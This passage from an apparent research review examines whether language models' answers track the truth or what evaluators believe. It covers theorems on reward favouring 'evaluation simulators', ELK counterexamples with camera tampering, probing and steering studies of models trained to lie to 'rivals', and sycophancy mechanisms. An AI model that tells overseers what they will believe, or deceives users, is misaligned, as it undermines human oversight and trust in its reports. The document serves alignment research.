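The reward has no arrow directly from Y, because the evaluator can only reward what they believe. An answer is truthful if D equals Y. It is honest if D is the most probable value of Y under the agent's own model of the world, given what the agent observes. A football referee who repeats a mistake by a usually reliable linesman is honest but not truthful. Friedl and colleagues proved that honesty and truthfulness coincide for sufficiently capable agents with enough information. They call an agent that gives the evaluator's best guess an evaluation simulator, a more general version of the human simulator.

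Whether training favors honesty depends on the kind of mistakes the evaluator makes. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 0.9 probability that the code contains a bug. If the evaluator errs at random on 10 percent of all code, it will judge the code "incorrect" with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so the honest answer, "incorrect", earns the most reward. Now suppose the evaluator never rejects correct code but overlooks this kind of bug 80 percent of the time. It will then judge the code "incorrect" with probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, so answering "correct" earns 0.82 on average and the honest answer only 0.18.

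Friedl and colleagues call a mistake learnable if the agent's best guess about the verdict differs from its best guess about the truth, as in the second case. They proved that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every agent that earns as much reward as possible is an evaluation simulator.

The other main theorem covers evaluators who make no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. An agent that reports the truth and an agent that reports what the evaluator believes then earn identical rewards on the training questions. If the training method does not favour one agent over another that does equally well, it may produce either one.

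This second result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It shows that training may produce an evaluation simulator, but not how likely that is, and it follows almost directly from the assumption of indifference. Real training methods are more likely to produce some equally successful solutions than others, and the proof does not rule out a method that favors honest ones. Friedl and colleagues themselves suggest using information from inside the model as feedback. They also assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, which may not hold for a very advanced system.

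The theorems also imply that a very capable evaluation simulator would have accurate beliefs about Y even while its answers follow E, and this implication is the more useful one for intervention tests. It follows from an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, used in the proof for learnable mistakes, which shows that very capable agents must have nearly accurate models of their environments. The same happens in the toy model, where t exists but h drives the answer. However, Friedl and colleagues allow for an agent that represents the world only implicitly, so the theorem does not guarantee that researchers could find a direction for Y in its activations.

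### Penalizing late variables

In the toy model, an early intervention favors truth because the model computes belief from truth. Christiano and colleagues considered using the same order of computation to train an honest reporter, the component that answers questions about the predictor's forecasts. The predictor computes what will happen in the vault before it generates the camera's video. A human simulator needs the finished video, but a direct translator can read what happened to the diamond from an earlier stage. They therefore proposed penalizing reporters that depend on variables the predictor computes late.

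In outline, the training loss becomes

L = L_answers + λ(C_read + C_report)

where C_read is the computation the predictor needs to produce the activations that the reporter reads, C_report is the reporter's own computation, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the last term, a reporter could read only the earliest variables and redo all of the predictor's work itself.

Suppose a thief steals the diamond behind a fake screen, and the screen later rips. If the predictor computes the theft at step 40 and the rip at step 100, the direct translator can answer "the diamond is gone" after step 40. The human simulator needs the result from step 100 to predict whether people will notice. The penalty therefore favors the direct translator.

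In their counterexample, the predictor instead works out what people will believe before it works out whether the diamond is safe. A very competent thief first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond in place, and will go through with the theft only if nobody can detect it. Suppose the predictor works out the tampering at step 30 and the theft at step 60. At step 30, it has not yet determined whether the diamond will be stolen, but it has determined that people will believe it is safe. A reporter can save computation by stopping as soon as it can establish either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so. This shortcut gives the right answer on training cases that people label correctly, but it wrongly reports that the diamond is safe when the competent thief steals it.

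The same thing could happen in a language model. The product 37 × 48 is 1,776, but "37 × 48 = 1,786" is about the right size and ends in the right digit, so a hurried reader might accept it. A model could estimate that reader's reaction from the size and last digit before it computed the full product. Poulis and colleagues found that a usable truth direction for arithmetic appears much later in the network than one for cities, which leaves many earlier layers where this estimate could form. A rule that preferred the candidate with the earliest effect would then select the belief feature. The usual practice of choosing the layer with the largest effect on the answer could also select it, as in the late layers of the toy model.

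Changing the form of the penalty does not solve the problem. The Alignment Research Center ran a contest for ways of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), and the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe several related proposals:

- Some entrants wanted to penalize reporters for reading many of the predictor's activations. But a small set of activations may be enough to determine what people will believe and not enough to determine what is true.
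- A reporter could have to use a fixed small set for each question. This fails if the predictor stores the same kind of fact in different places on different occasions.
- Researchers could give many reporters random subsets, in the hope that some subsets would allow translation but not simulation. If simulation needs far fewer activations, almost every subset that allows translation will also allow simulation.

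Another proposal, from Abram Demski, used interventions directly. Researchers would make the smallest change to the predictor's state that changed the reporter's answer to one question, then rerun the later computation and ask people whether the reporter's other answers fit the change. The counterexample is a reporter that checks one part of the predictor for signs of tampering. If it detects a change there, it decodes the change as a description of a hypothetical situation and answers as a person would in that situation. Its answers are consistent with one another, so it passes the test without translating the predictor's model of the world.

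A reporter is unlikely to develop this trick unless training rewards it for passing the test. The counterexample is therefore a stronger objection to training a model on intervention results than to testing a finished model. Training only a direction falls between the two, because the model stays fixed but the search may still find an unusual pathway that passes the test.

### Whether truth is easier to learn

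Training might favor truth without a special penalty if truth is the simplest rule that fits the labels. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that neural networks tend to learn simple functions first. It also cites experiments in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels avoided some of the weaker model's mistakes but repeated others. But Harris and colleagues expect models to learn systematic errors, such as agreeing with the user, because a simple rule predicts them.

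Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested how a model treats random and systematic errors. Krestnikov trained small transformers from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The test compared the probability of the correct solution with the total probability of all the wrong solutions that the error-generating program could produce. A model that copied the frequencies in its training data would give the correct solution 50 percent of the combined probability.

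| Errors in the training data | Share for the correct solution, 86 million parameters |
|---|---|
| A random error for each problem | 59.0% |
| One consistent false rule for each type of problem | 48.8% |

The model preferred correct solutions to random errors but not to consistent false rules. The second row is slightly below 50 percent mostly because the false solutions were shorter. On these problems, smaller models did not prefer correct solutions even to random errors. In models with 418 million to 3 billion parameters, the correct solution's share fell from about 55 to 43 percent when the model could learn which wrong solution would appear.

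The one exception was a consistent rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in a solution, where the correct solution still had a share of 55.6 percent. Krestnikov originally proposed that models prefer truth because it allows a shorter description of the data, but two experiments designed to show this did not. The results still fit the theorem about learnable mistakes, since popular misconceptions are consistent and a model can learn to predict them. But they concern which solution a model prefers and do not show whether it has separate variables for truth and belief.

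Christiano and colleagues considered penalizing complexity and computation time. These penalties seem to favor a direct translator, which needs only to find the relevant concepts in the predictor, over a human simulator, which has to contain a whole model of how people reason. But the translator becomes more complicated as the predictor's way of describing the world moves further from ours. If the predictor reasoned about atoms or fields, even "How many people are in the room?" might need a very long translation, while the human simulator would stay the same size.

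"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a penalty on computation time as somewhat more promising. The direct translator can reuse inferences the predictor has already made, while the human simulator has to work out what a person would infer. The penalty favours the direct translator only if training includes questions for which simulating a person's inferences takes longer than translating the predictor's. The paper does not rule out that someone could build such a dataset.

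These comparisons assume that the human simulator has to build its own model of people. A language model already needs one to predict what people write, and Christiano and colleagues considered it almost inevitable that a predictor and reporter trained together would share such a model. If belief and truth each lie along a direction, reading either one takes very little extra computation, so simplicity would not favor reading truth over belief.

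Truth may still take less computation than human belief, because in the toy model h depends on t plus a judgment about whether people can check the facts. A model that answered from t alone could skip that judgment and would lose reward only when people were fooled. How strongly training favors belief would then depend on how often it included questions that fool people.

### Whether pretrained models only simulate people

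A more radical view is that a model trained only to predict text has no truth feature. Its supporters argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate whatever produces human text, including individual writers, groups of editors and fictional characters. The closest thing to the model's own belief would be a broad consensus based on all the evidence in its training data. On this view, the model might form that consensus around its middle layers and then adjust it to suit the writer it is imitating. Something more like a single speaker's belief could appear only after further training as an assistant.

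If this is right, no test can find a truth feature in a pretrained model, and the best candidate would be the direction for the consensus. Du, Li and colleagues found that the truth direction in two models hardly changed when further training turned them into assistants, so known truth directions would mostly be directions for the consensus even in assistants.

Critics reply that a model predicts text better if it represents reality separately from what anyone believes about it. Suppose that children in a story expect to find cookies in the kitchen, but their father has eaten them all. To predict what they find, a model has to keep track of the cookies as well as the children's expectations. It therefore needs to represent something other than the characters' beliefs, but the story's author also knows where the cookies went, so simulating the author would be enough to make the prediction.

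The critics' case is stronger for text that records observations. Friedl and colleagues use Neptune as an example of a hidden variable. Astronomers inferred its existence from irregularities in Uranus's orbit before Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. A model trained to predict tables of Uranus's positions would do better if it represented the pull of another planet, even if the people who compiled the tables didn't suspect one. Pretraining can therefore reward a model for representing facts that no writer knew.

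It doesn't follow that the model has a single feature representing whether any given sentence is true. It might use its representation of the hidden planet to predict positions without connecting it to the sentence "There is a planet beyond Uranus." Well-informed consensus also matches the truth for most everyday statements, so representing the two separately would do little to improve a model's text predictions.

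### Whether honesty training changes the result

Developers can try to make a model's answers depend on truth by rewarding it for true ones. An agent rewarded this way does best by giving the answer it considers most probable. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a referee whose calls are checked after every match by an infallible video review. The referee will sometimes be wrong but has no reason to say anything he doesn't believe. Developers can give this reward only on questions whose answers someone can establish, and the model may behave differently on other questions.

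The training can be extended with information that an ordinary reviewer lacks. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes a method for training a second persona to report honestly on a model's answers. The paper warns against using data that someone could have produced by looking only at the model's output, because the model's easiest strategy would then be to simulate that person. Instead, another model writes the training data after seeing a biased and an unbiased version of the hidden instructions, along with the response each produced. This makes it harder to succeed by simulating an ordinary reviewer, but the model could still learn to simulate a reviewer who had seen the instructions.

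Harris and colleagues instead told the model during training how reliable its evaluator was. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct one-digit additions with a user's proposed answer and asked whether the answer was correct. Rejecting a wrong answer earned a reward of 1. Accepting it earned s, a number between 0.5 and 1.5 that represented how much the evaluator liked agreement. The prompt described the evaluator's level of s. They then tested the model with a description not used in training, of an evaluator who gave no reward for accepting a wrong answer.

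False agreement averaged 21.6 percent, compared with 47.9 percent for training without descriptions and 47.6 percent for training with randomly shuffled ones. The model learned to follow the description in six of the nine runs, but in the other three it kept agreeing with the user much as the original model had.

This shows that a model can sometimes extrapolate from biased evaluators to a stricter one. It doesn't show that the answers depend on truth, because a strict evaluator would always be right about one-digit additions, so simulating one would give the same answers. The reward was also fairly mild, since accepting a wrong answer earned 1 on average, the same as rejecting it, if all values of s were equally likely.

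The Alignment Research Center had raised a related objection to contest entries that trained a model on data from increasingly careful evaluators, each with a label, and then asked for a perfect evaluator's answer. The model might learn how the labels relate to the evaluators who produced the data. Its response to a label that no real evaluator could have would then be unpredictable and might not be true.

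If honesty training did work, it would also change the result of an intervention test. Suppose the score in the toy model is 4h + wt, and honesty training increases w. When people are fooled by a false statement, the score is 4 − w, so the model gives the true answer only if w is above 4. In late layers, flipping t changes the score by 2w and flipping h changes it by 8, so truth has the larger effect only if w is above 4. In this toy model, a late-layer test on answers therefore identifies truth only if the model would already answer truthfully when people are fooled. Researchers would need some questions on which they know that people are wrong before using such a test to find out what a model knows beyond what people can check.

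## Experiments in which the answer and the truth come apart

To test whether a direction tracks the truth or only drives a model's answers, researchers need statements whose truth they know and for which the model's answer differs from the truth. They can train or instruct a model to give false answers, or collect questions that it gets wrong. Some studies contrast the truth with the answer that the task prescribes, others with the model's own prediction, which may be mistaken, or with the belief of a person mentioned in the prompt. A direction that passes a test using one of these contrasts could still fail a test using another.

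### Models trained to make Bob's mistakes

Mallen and Belrose (2023) ran an early version of such a test in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*. They fine-tuned eight open models to judge sums as one of two characters would, depending on which character the prompt names. Alice is always right. Bob thinks the first digit of every sum is one higher than it really is, so he accepts "3 + 29 = 42" and rejects "3 + 29 = 32".

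A probe trained on Alice's prompts might learn to detect either correct sums or the answer the model is about to give, because the two match on those prompts. They differ on Bob's prompts, where probes in the middle layers mostly still detected correct sums. When trained only on Alice's easy sums, a difference-in-means probe scored 0.81 on Bob's hard ones and a logistic regression probe scored 0.74, where chance is 0.5. In later layers, some probes followed the model's answer instead.

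Mallen and Belrose also tried contrast-consistent search, because it uses no labels and so can't learn to imitate a person who labels the data. It scored 0.71 when trained on Alice's easy sums, but only 0.53 when trained on all the prompts of both characters.

The experiment separates the truth from the model's own output, but not from a person's belief, because Alice believes exactly the true sums. Probes trained on Bob's verdicts tended to keep tracking Bob's view when the prompt named Alice, so the models seem to have represented both characters' verdicts whichever one was named. The direction for "correct" may therefore be a direction for "what Alice would say". Mallen and Belrose only read the activations, so they did not find out which feature the answers depended on.

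### A game with an ally and a rival

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, combined a similar design with steering. The prompt states a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. The user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit's value. The model is supposed to tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers in a letter code that changes on every trial, such as K for 1 and L for 0, so a probe can't succeed by detecting a particular letter. Some models learned this policy through rewards, and others were told to deceive rivals.

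On ally trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are identical. A probe trained on those trials to find the truth is therefore the same probe, number for number, as one trained to find the prescribed answer. On rival trials the two labels are opposites, so a probe that scores a against the truth must score 1 − a against the prescribed answer. A score near 0 means that the probe ranks the trials almost perfectly in reverse, and Jayabahu found such scores in most of the models that reliably lied to rivals:

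| Model | False answers to rivals | Probe trained on allies only | Probe trained on allies and rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, rewarded | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, rewarded | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The scores are for rival trials at the final layer. Mistral had learned to give rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, so about half of its answers were false.

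A probe trained on both kinds of trial recovered the true bit perfectly in every case. It can't have done this just by reading the prescribed answer, because the true bit equals the prescribed answer for allies and its opposite for rivals. No weighted sum of "prescribed answer" and "is a rival" can reproduce that pattern. However, the probe had about twice as many training examples, and Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal numbers.

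A probe that classifies ally trials perfectly can still fail on rival trials. In one experiment with an instructed Llama-3.1-8B, two probes classified held-out ally trials perfectly but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival trials.

Jayabahu then steered Gemma along both directions at layer 32 of 42. When the true bit was 1, the instructed version told rivals the truth 41.9 percent of the time without steering. Steering along the ally-only direction produced shares from 16.1 to 92.9 percent, depending on the dose, while the direction trained on both kinds of trial produced shares from only 36.5 to 52.4 percent. Choosing the direction with the larger effect on the answers would therefore select the ally-only direction, which ranks the truth in reverse on rival trials. This is the same mistake as in the toy model, where human belief influenced the answers more than truth did.

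In the reward-trained version, adding the direction for the true bit made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful, even when the added vector was 1.35 times as long as a typical activation. This model never told rivals the truth before steering, so the test could detect only an increase in truthful answers. The null result is still fairly informative because two positive controls worked. Swapping the whole activation flipped every answer, and adding the ally-only direction at comparable strengths changed answers.

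The effect that a genuine truth feature should have in this game is less obvious. Suppose the model reads the true bit and reverses it for a rival, so that it answers 0 when the bit is 1. Pushing its representation of the bit further toward 1 should leave that false answer unchanged, while pushing it toward 0 should make the model answer 1, which is true. Jayabahu tried both signs, and neither worked in the reward-trained model, so the later layers probably do not take the bit from this direction and reverse it. The reversal may already have happened by layer 32.

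In the instructed model, pushing the bit toward 1 made the model answer 1 more often. If later layers reversed the bit, the model should have answered 1 less often, so the direction probably influenced the answer more directly. Jayabahu does not draw this conclusion, and notes that adding the same vector on every trial can't distinguish a truth feature the model uses from a general bias toward one answer.

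The effects also depended on the layer. At layers 8 and 16 of the instructed model, the two directions were nearly identical (cosine similarity above 0.98) and had similar effects. They had separated by layer 24, where large doses along either one controlled the answer completely. At layer 40, neither had much effect.

Ablating the direction left the model's behavior unchanged, but a new probe could still recover the bit perfectly from what remained. Removing up to eight dimensions never eliminated the bit completely, so the unchanged behavior is not evidence that the model doesn't use it.

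Since the prompt states the bit, the successful probe might be detecting a copy of the prompt rather than the model's own conclusion. Jayabahu checked this with an experiment in which the model has to infer the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. In an instructed Gemma model, the probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. This suggests that such a probe can also detect a bit the model has inferred. But the queue experiment adds little to the causal evidence, because the models lied less reliably in it and it is unclear from the steering records which version of Gemma was steered.

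The game separates the truth from the prescribed answer. It provides no evidence about human belief, and it can barely separate the prescribed answer from the answer the model gives, because the models that lied most reliably almost always gave the prescribed answer.

### A trained subspace that contained the model's verdict

A model's answer can also differ from the truth because the model has miscalculated. *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* studied three models judging whether arithmetic statements were correct. It used distributed alignment search, which trains a subspace for its effect on the output, and found one that could change the models' wrong verdicts into right ones. By the usual standard, this would be evidence of an "arithmetic truth" feature.

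Two probes showed that the subspace encoded the answer the model was going to give, rather than whether the statement was correct. On statements not used in training, a probe for the model's verdict was perfect, while a probe for correctness performed at chance.

Intervening on a subspace that stores only the model's verdict can still correct the model's mistakes. Suppose a model wrongly accepts "37 + 15 = 62". Replacing the subspace's contents with those from a statement the model rejects changes the answer to "false", which is right. The correction comes from the experimenters' choice of which statement to copy from, since nothing in the subspace depends on the actual sum.

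The probe for truth performed near chance, which implies that the model's verdicts were almost unrelated to the truth on the test statements. If the verdicts had been right more often than wrong, the probe could have beaten chance by detecting the verdict. The model may not have worked out the sums at all, in which case there was no truth feature to find. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, they did get the right results, but by a route that bypassed the subspace.

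This experiment tests the model's own prediction against the truth, and its check is easy to add to other experiments. It requires statements that the model gets wrong, which many steering studies leave out. Yu and colleagues, for example, scored their truth cones only on statements the model had answered correctly, where its verdict matches the truth. Tiwari and colleagues included many wrong answers, but produced them by telling the model to answer incorrectly.

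### Negated statements before and after post-training

In the arithmetic study, the model may never have had the right answer. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) looked for cases where a model represents the truth but its answers don't depend on it. He also examined what changes when further training fixes the answers. He compared six base models, trained only to predict text, with the assistants developers made from them. One test used 748 pairs of negated statements like "The city of Bokaro is not in China", which is true because Bokaro is in India.

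Laubrock measured sensitivity with d′, a quantity from the psychology of perception. If AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, then

d′ = √2 · z(AUC)

where z converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A d′ of 0 is chance, a negative value means that the order is reversed, and 4.54 is the highest value possible with 748 pairs. The measure uses the model's relative preference for "True" over "False", so a general tendency to say "False" doesn't affect it.

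| Model | Probe, base model | Answers, base model | Answers, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |

Probes could perfectly distinguish true from false statements in every base model, but the answers from base OLMo 2 favored the true statement in only about 71 percent of comparisons, and those from base Apertus in about 27 percent. Post-training fixed this problem in both models. The two Gemma models also improved, but their low base scores are less reliable because the base versions seldom answered with either "True" or "False". OLMo 3 and Qwen3 did not have the problem before post-training.

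When Laubrock applied a probe trained on plain statements to negated ones, it ranked them in reverse in OLMo 2 (−1.28) and Apertus (−1.43). The probe had apparently learned to detect whether the city and country belong together, ignoring the word "not". The base models' answers may have followed the same association, although Laubrock did not test this statement by statement. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, the same kind of probe ranked the negated statements correctly.

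Marks and Tegmark tried to weaken this association by training on plain and negated statements together. Laubrock used only negated statements to train the probes that got perfect scores, so those probes could have succeeded by using the association in reverse. The results therefore do not establish that the base models represented the truth of negated statements.

In patching experiments, Laubrock copied activations from a fine-tuned model into its base version and measured how much of the improvement from fine-tuning transferred. In Apertus, copying the activations at the words of the statement transferred at most 23 percent of the improvement, so most of the change was at the positions just before the answer. This fits the idea that post-training changes how a model uses what it represents. But in OLMo 2, copying the statement's activations at layer 12 transferred 82 percent, so fine-tuning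 seems to have changed how that model represents a negated statement.

The steering results also changed with training. Laubrock shifted the activation at the answer position by two standard deviations along the direction that separates true from false negated statements. After fine-tuning, this moved the log-odds of the answer by 0.36 in Apertus and 1.07 in OLMo 2, more than control directions did. In the base models it moved them by 0.14 and 0.09, no more than the controls did. So a direction can separate true from false perfectly both before and after training but clearly affect the answers only afterward. The comparison is not very sensitive, because even the direction along which the base models' own answers varied had barely more effect than the controls. Once the answers are right, the truth and answer directions coincide, so a successful steering test can no longer distinguish between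 them.

Like the arithmetic study, this one compares the truth with the model's own prediction. The false answers, such as that Bokaro is in China, probably come from word associations and are not common misconceptions.

Training can also make a model's answers negatively related to the truth. Laubrock asked the same models whether German texts came from a person or an AI system. Post-training lowered the average sensitivity of their answers to this question by 0.34 on the d′ scale, even though probes could separate the texts well. He then fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 1,994 correctly labeled news articles, mixed with ordinary conversations. Its sensitivity rose to 4.28 on new articles, compared with −0.30 after training on the conversations alone. On students' chat messages, however, it fell to −0.58, because the features that mark AI-written news do not mark AI-written chat messages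 in the same way. Although the labels were correct, the model had learned to rely on a feature that matched the truth only for texts like those in its training data.

### Evidence that contradicts common sense

The experiment closest to a conflict between truth and popular belief is in *Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026), which asked models about invented worlds where the stated evidence contradicts common sense, for example that smoking prevents lung cancer. Ding and Zhang trained a probe only on questions where the evidence and common sense agree, so it could have learned to detect either. On 80 questions where the two conflict, the probe's output matched the evidence at least 96.9 percent of the time in each of the eight models, while the models' own answers were correct only 35 to 52.5 percent of the time.

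The answers were close to chance, whereas a model that consistently followed common sense would get nearly all of these questions wrong. The answers may therefore not depend much on either the evidence or popular belief, although Ding and Zhang describe them as reverting to common sense.

Ding and Zhang's interventions on Qwen2.5-7B gave mixed results. They took a direction from the differences between questions and versions with cause and effect reversed. Removing this direction erased 96 percent of the difference between the model's next-word predictions for the two versions, while removing a random direction erased almost none. Yet changing the value along the direction did not flip the model's answers. Replacing the whole activation with one from a matching common-sense question corrected 57 percent of the model's wrong answers.

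These results don't show that the model used the evidence-supported answer. LEACE, which is designed to erase all the information about the answer that a linear probe can detect, removed only 22 percent of the difference between the paired predictions. Much of the chosen direction's effect therefore probably came from other differences between the questions, such as which event comes first.

### Agreeing with a user's false belief

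Sycophancy tests separate a person's belief from the truth more directly, because the user can state a false belief. If the model answers correctly when nobody offers an opinion, its agreement with the user can't be due to ignorance.

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, used this design with arithmetic and simple facts. A user might say "I believe 18 − 12 = 5" and ask for the model's view. The researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. They then fitted one difference-in-means direction for agreement with false claims and another for agreement with true ones. In Qwen3-30B, the cosine similarity between the two directions fell from about 0.99 in the early layers to about 0.07 by layer 25.

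They steered along each direction and measured how much both kinds of agreement, as well as praise of the user, changed. These are averages over all the layers, in percentage points:

| Model | Direction | Change in the target behavior | Largest change in another behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Agreement with false claims | 16.63 | 1.02 |
| Qwen3-30B | Agreement with true claims | 8.67 | 0.40 |
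| Qwen3-4B | Agreement with false claims | 10.40 | 1.51 |
| Qwen3-4B | Agreement with true claims | 4.13 | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Agreement with false claims | 7.09 | 0.55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Agreement with true claims | 7.55 | 2.20 |

The experiment's starting point could produce much of this seemingly clean separation. Because of the filter, the unsteered models accepted every true claim and almost no false ones, so Vennemeyer and colleagues steered toward agreement with false claims and away from agreement with true ones. Suppose both directions only changed how agreeable the model was in general. Making it more agreeable would then raise acceptance only of false claims, since it already accepted every true one, and making it less agreeable would lower acceptance mainly of true claims, since it accepted almost no false ones. A single agreement feature could thus give the same pattern.

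A harder test avoids part of this problem. On questions about popular misconceptions from TruthfulQA, the unsteered Qwen3-30B agreed with misinformation in 49.8 percent of its answers, so steering could raise or lower that rate. The direction for false agreement still changed its target behavior 4.5 times as much as any other behavior, and the direction for true agreement changed its target 2.9 times as much. This supports a real separation between the two behaviors, though a less complete one. The researchers did not check that the model knew the right answers to these questions, so some of the agreement may have come from ignorance.

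*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) tested a single direction in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the difference between disagreement and agreement in general. For each topic, the user took one position and, in a separate conversation, the opposite one. A model that agrees with both is probably deferring to the user. Steering toward disagreement reduced agreement on such topics by 89 percent and agreement with well-established facts, such as that the Earth is round, by 14 percent. Before steering, agreement was similarly high in both groups.

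The activations for the two kinds of agreement occupied different parts of the space, yet the steering direction overlapped equally with both. A model can therefore represent a distinction that a particular steering vector doesn't capture. However, Buchan's comparison doesn't directly concern false beliefs. Six of the seven topics on which the model deferred were matters of taste, such as whether cats are better than dogs. The model rejected plainly false claims about 95 percent of the time even without steering.

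In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) separated the user's belief from the answer by finding where each enters the computation. They chose multiple-choice questions that a model answered correctly when the user gave no opinion but got wrong when the user added one, such as "I believe the answer is (B)". They then copied activations at the last token from the run without an opinion into the run with one. As a control, they used prompts without an opinion in which the right answer had moved to another letter.

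In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, copying began to undo the user's influence at about layer 12, whereas in the control prompts it had almost no effect before layer 17. The user's opinion thus reached the last token several layers before the model selected an answer. Chen and colleagues traced the opinion's influence to a small set of attention heads. Probes could read the user's suggested answer from these heads' outputs but recovered little about the correct answer. Disabling the heads removed most of the sycophantic agreement and barely lowered accuracy on questions without an opinion. Eight of the ten most influential heads were the same when the model wrote free-form answers to trivia questions, so they do more than carry the letter of a multiple-choice option.

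This is the clearest separation so far between a feature for somebody's belief and the process that retrieves a fact. It is uncertain how far it extends to other kinds of deference. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compares sycophancy about facts with sycophancy about opinions, and reports that Gemma-3-12B represents the two in a more unified way than Llama-3.1-8B does.

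The heads may also respond to any claim in the prompt, not just a user's belief. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) found that models also revise their answers in response to other sources, and do so more when a claim appears better supported. The internal components behind deference to users also contributed to this general updating. Disabling them could therefore make a model worse at learning from good evidence, and measuring accuracy on questions without added information would not reveal this.

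Disabling the heads that copy a user's stated opinion need not affect a human-simulation feature, because the model only has to copy that opinion from the prompt, whereas a human simulator has to infer a belief that nobody has stated. A small change in how the user applies pressure can also involve different parts of the model. Chen and colleagues found that when the user asked only "Are you sure?", without suggesting an answer, a separate set of heads suppressed the original correct answer.

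## Effects on reasoning, choices and other uses of a belief

Most of these experiments measured only the model's answer to a question, but a belief normally affects much more. Someone who believes that a bridge is closed will say so if asked, and will also take another road and set off earlier. Similarly, several later computations in the model should use a truth feature. A direction that changes only the model's stated answers may represent no more than what people would accept, so a direction is a much better candidate if it also changes the model's forecasts and choices in ways that fit the statement.

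### The criterion of use

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) sets four requirements for treating an internal representation as a belief. The representation should be accurate about settled facts, coherent across related sentences, and uniform across subjects, so that the same direction works for cities and for numbers. The fourth requirement, use, is that the model should tend to rely on the representation to determine its output, in a role appropriate for a belief. A representation can meet each requirement to a greater or lesser degree.

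An invented example shows how researchers could test whether a model uses a representation as a belief. A prompt describes someone who is leaving the house in the rain, wants to stay dry, and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model recommends the umbrella. Researchers then push the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward falsehood. If the model now recommends the newspaper, which gives at least some protection, this is evidence that the representation works as a belief. The newspaper is the sensible choice for somebody who thinks umbrellas don't work, whereas a general disturbance might just as easily have produced the apple. In a second example, pushing "75 is bigger than 50" toward falsehood makes the model recommend a $75 record player as cheaper than a $50 one.

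Testing whether a model uses a belief is harder than testing whether it uses a grammatical feature. If researchers change a model's representation of "People" from plural to singular, the next word should change from "are" to "is". The effect of a belief also depends on the model's aim. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that true beliefs would help both a model that aims to inform people and one that aims to deceive them, but the two models would write very different things.

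The umbrella example is also hard to test in practice, because the sentence about umbrellas doesn't appear in the prompt and a direction fitted to the ends of statements has no obvious place to act. More seriously, a human-simulation feature could produce the same result. A model trained on human approval might recommend the umbrella because people believe that umbrellas keep them dry. Weakening its representation of that belief would then make it more likely to recommend the newspaper, even if its representation of the facts stayed the same.

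### A causal condition on knowledge

Christiano and colleagues considered a related condition for saying that a model knows a fact. Some feature of the model's computation should correlate with the fact, and that correlation should help lower the model's loss, the penalty that training minimizes. They did not consider this a finished definition, and thought people would have to judge what counts as knowledge until someone solved the problem of defining it. But they thought the training methods they examined failed under any reasonable definition.

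The condition excludes information that a probe can read but the model never uses. It also excludes a direction that has an effect only through a normally inactive pathway, because the direction's correlation with truth does not reduce the loss when nobody intervenes.

Researchers could test the condition by randomly exchanging the values along a candidate direction between statements. Later layers would still receive ordinary values, but these would no longer correlate with truth. Suppose a text continues in one of two ways depending on whether a statement is true, and the model gives the right continuation a probability of 0.8 when the value is correct and 0.2 when it is wrong. The loss is −ln 0.8 = 0.22 in the first case and −ln 0.2 = 1.61 in the second. After random exchange, half of the values are wrong and the average loss is 0.92, so the correlation with truth had reduced the average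 loss by 0.69.

The result depends on which loss researchers measure. If training rewards human approval, a feature that matches people's verdicts lowers the loss on stated answers. By this condition, the model then has knowledge of what people believe. To find knowledge of the facts themselves, researchers need an output that depends on the facts even when people believe otherwise.

### A second output for the toy model

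The earlier toy model, in which the stated answer depends on 4h + 0.5t, shows how much difference such an output can make. Here t again stands for truth and h for expected human belief, each either 1 or −1. Suppose the model also forecasts whether a plan that relies on the statement will succeed, using 3t, and whether people will accept the statement, using 3h. For a false statement that fools people, t is −1 and h is 1:

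| What is flipped | Stated answer | Forecast of the plan | Forecast of people's reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.5, TRUE | −3, failure | 3, acceptance |
| h | −4.5, FALSE | −3, failure | −3, rejection |
| t | 4.5, TRUE | 3, success | 3, acceptance |

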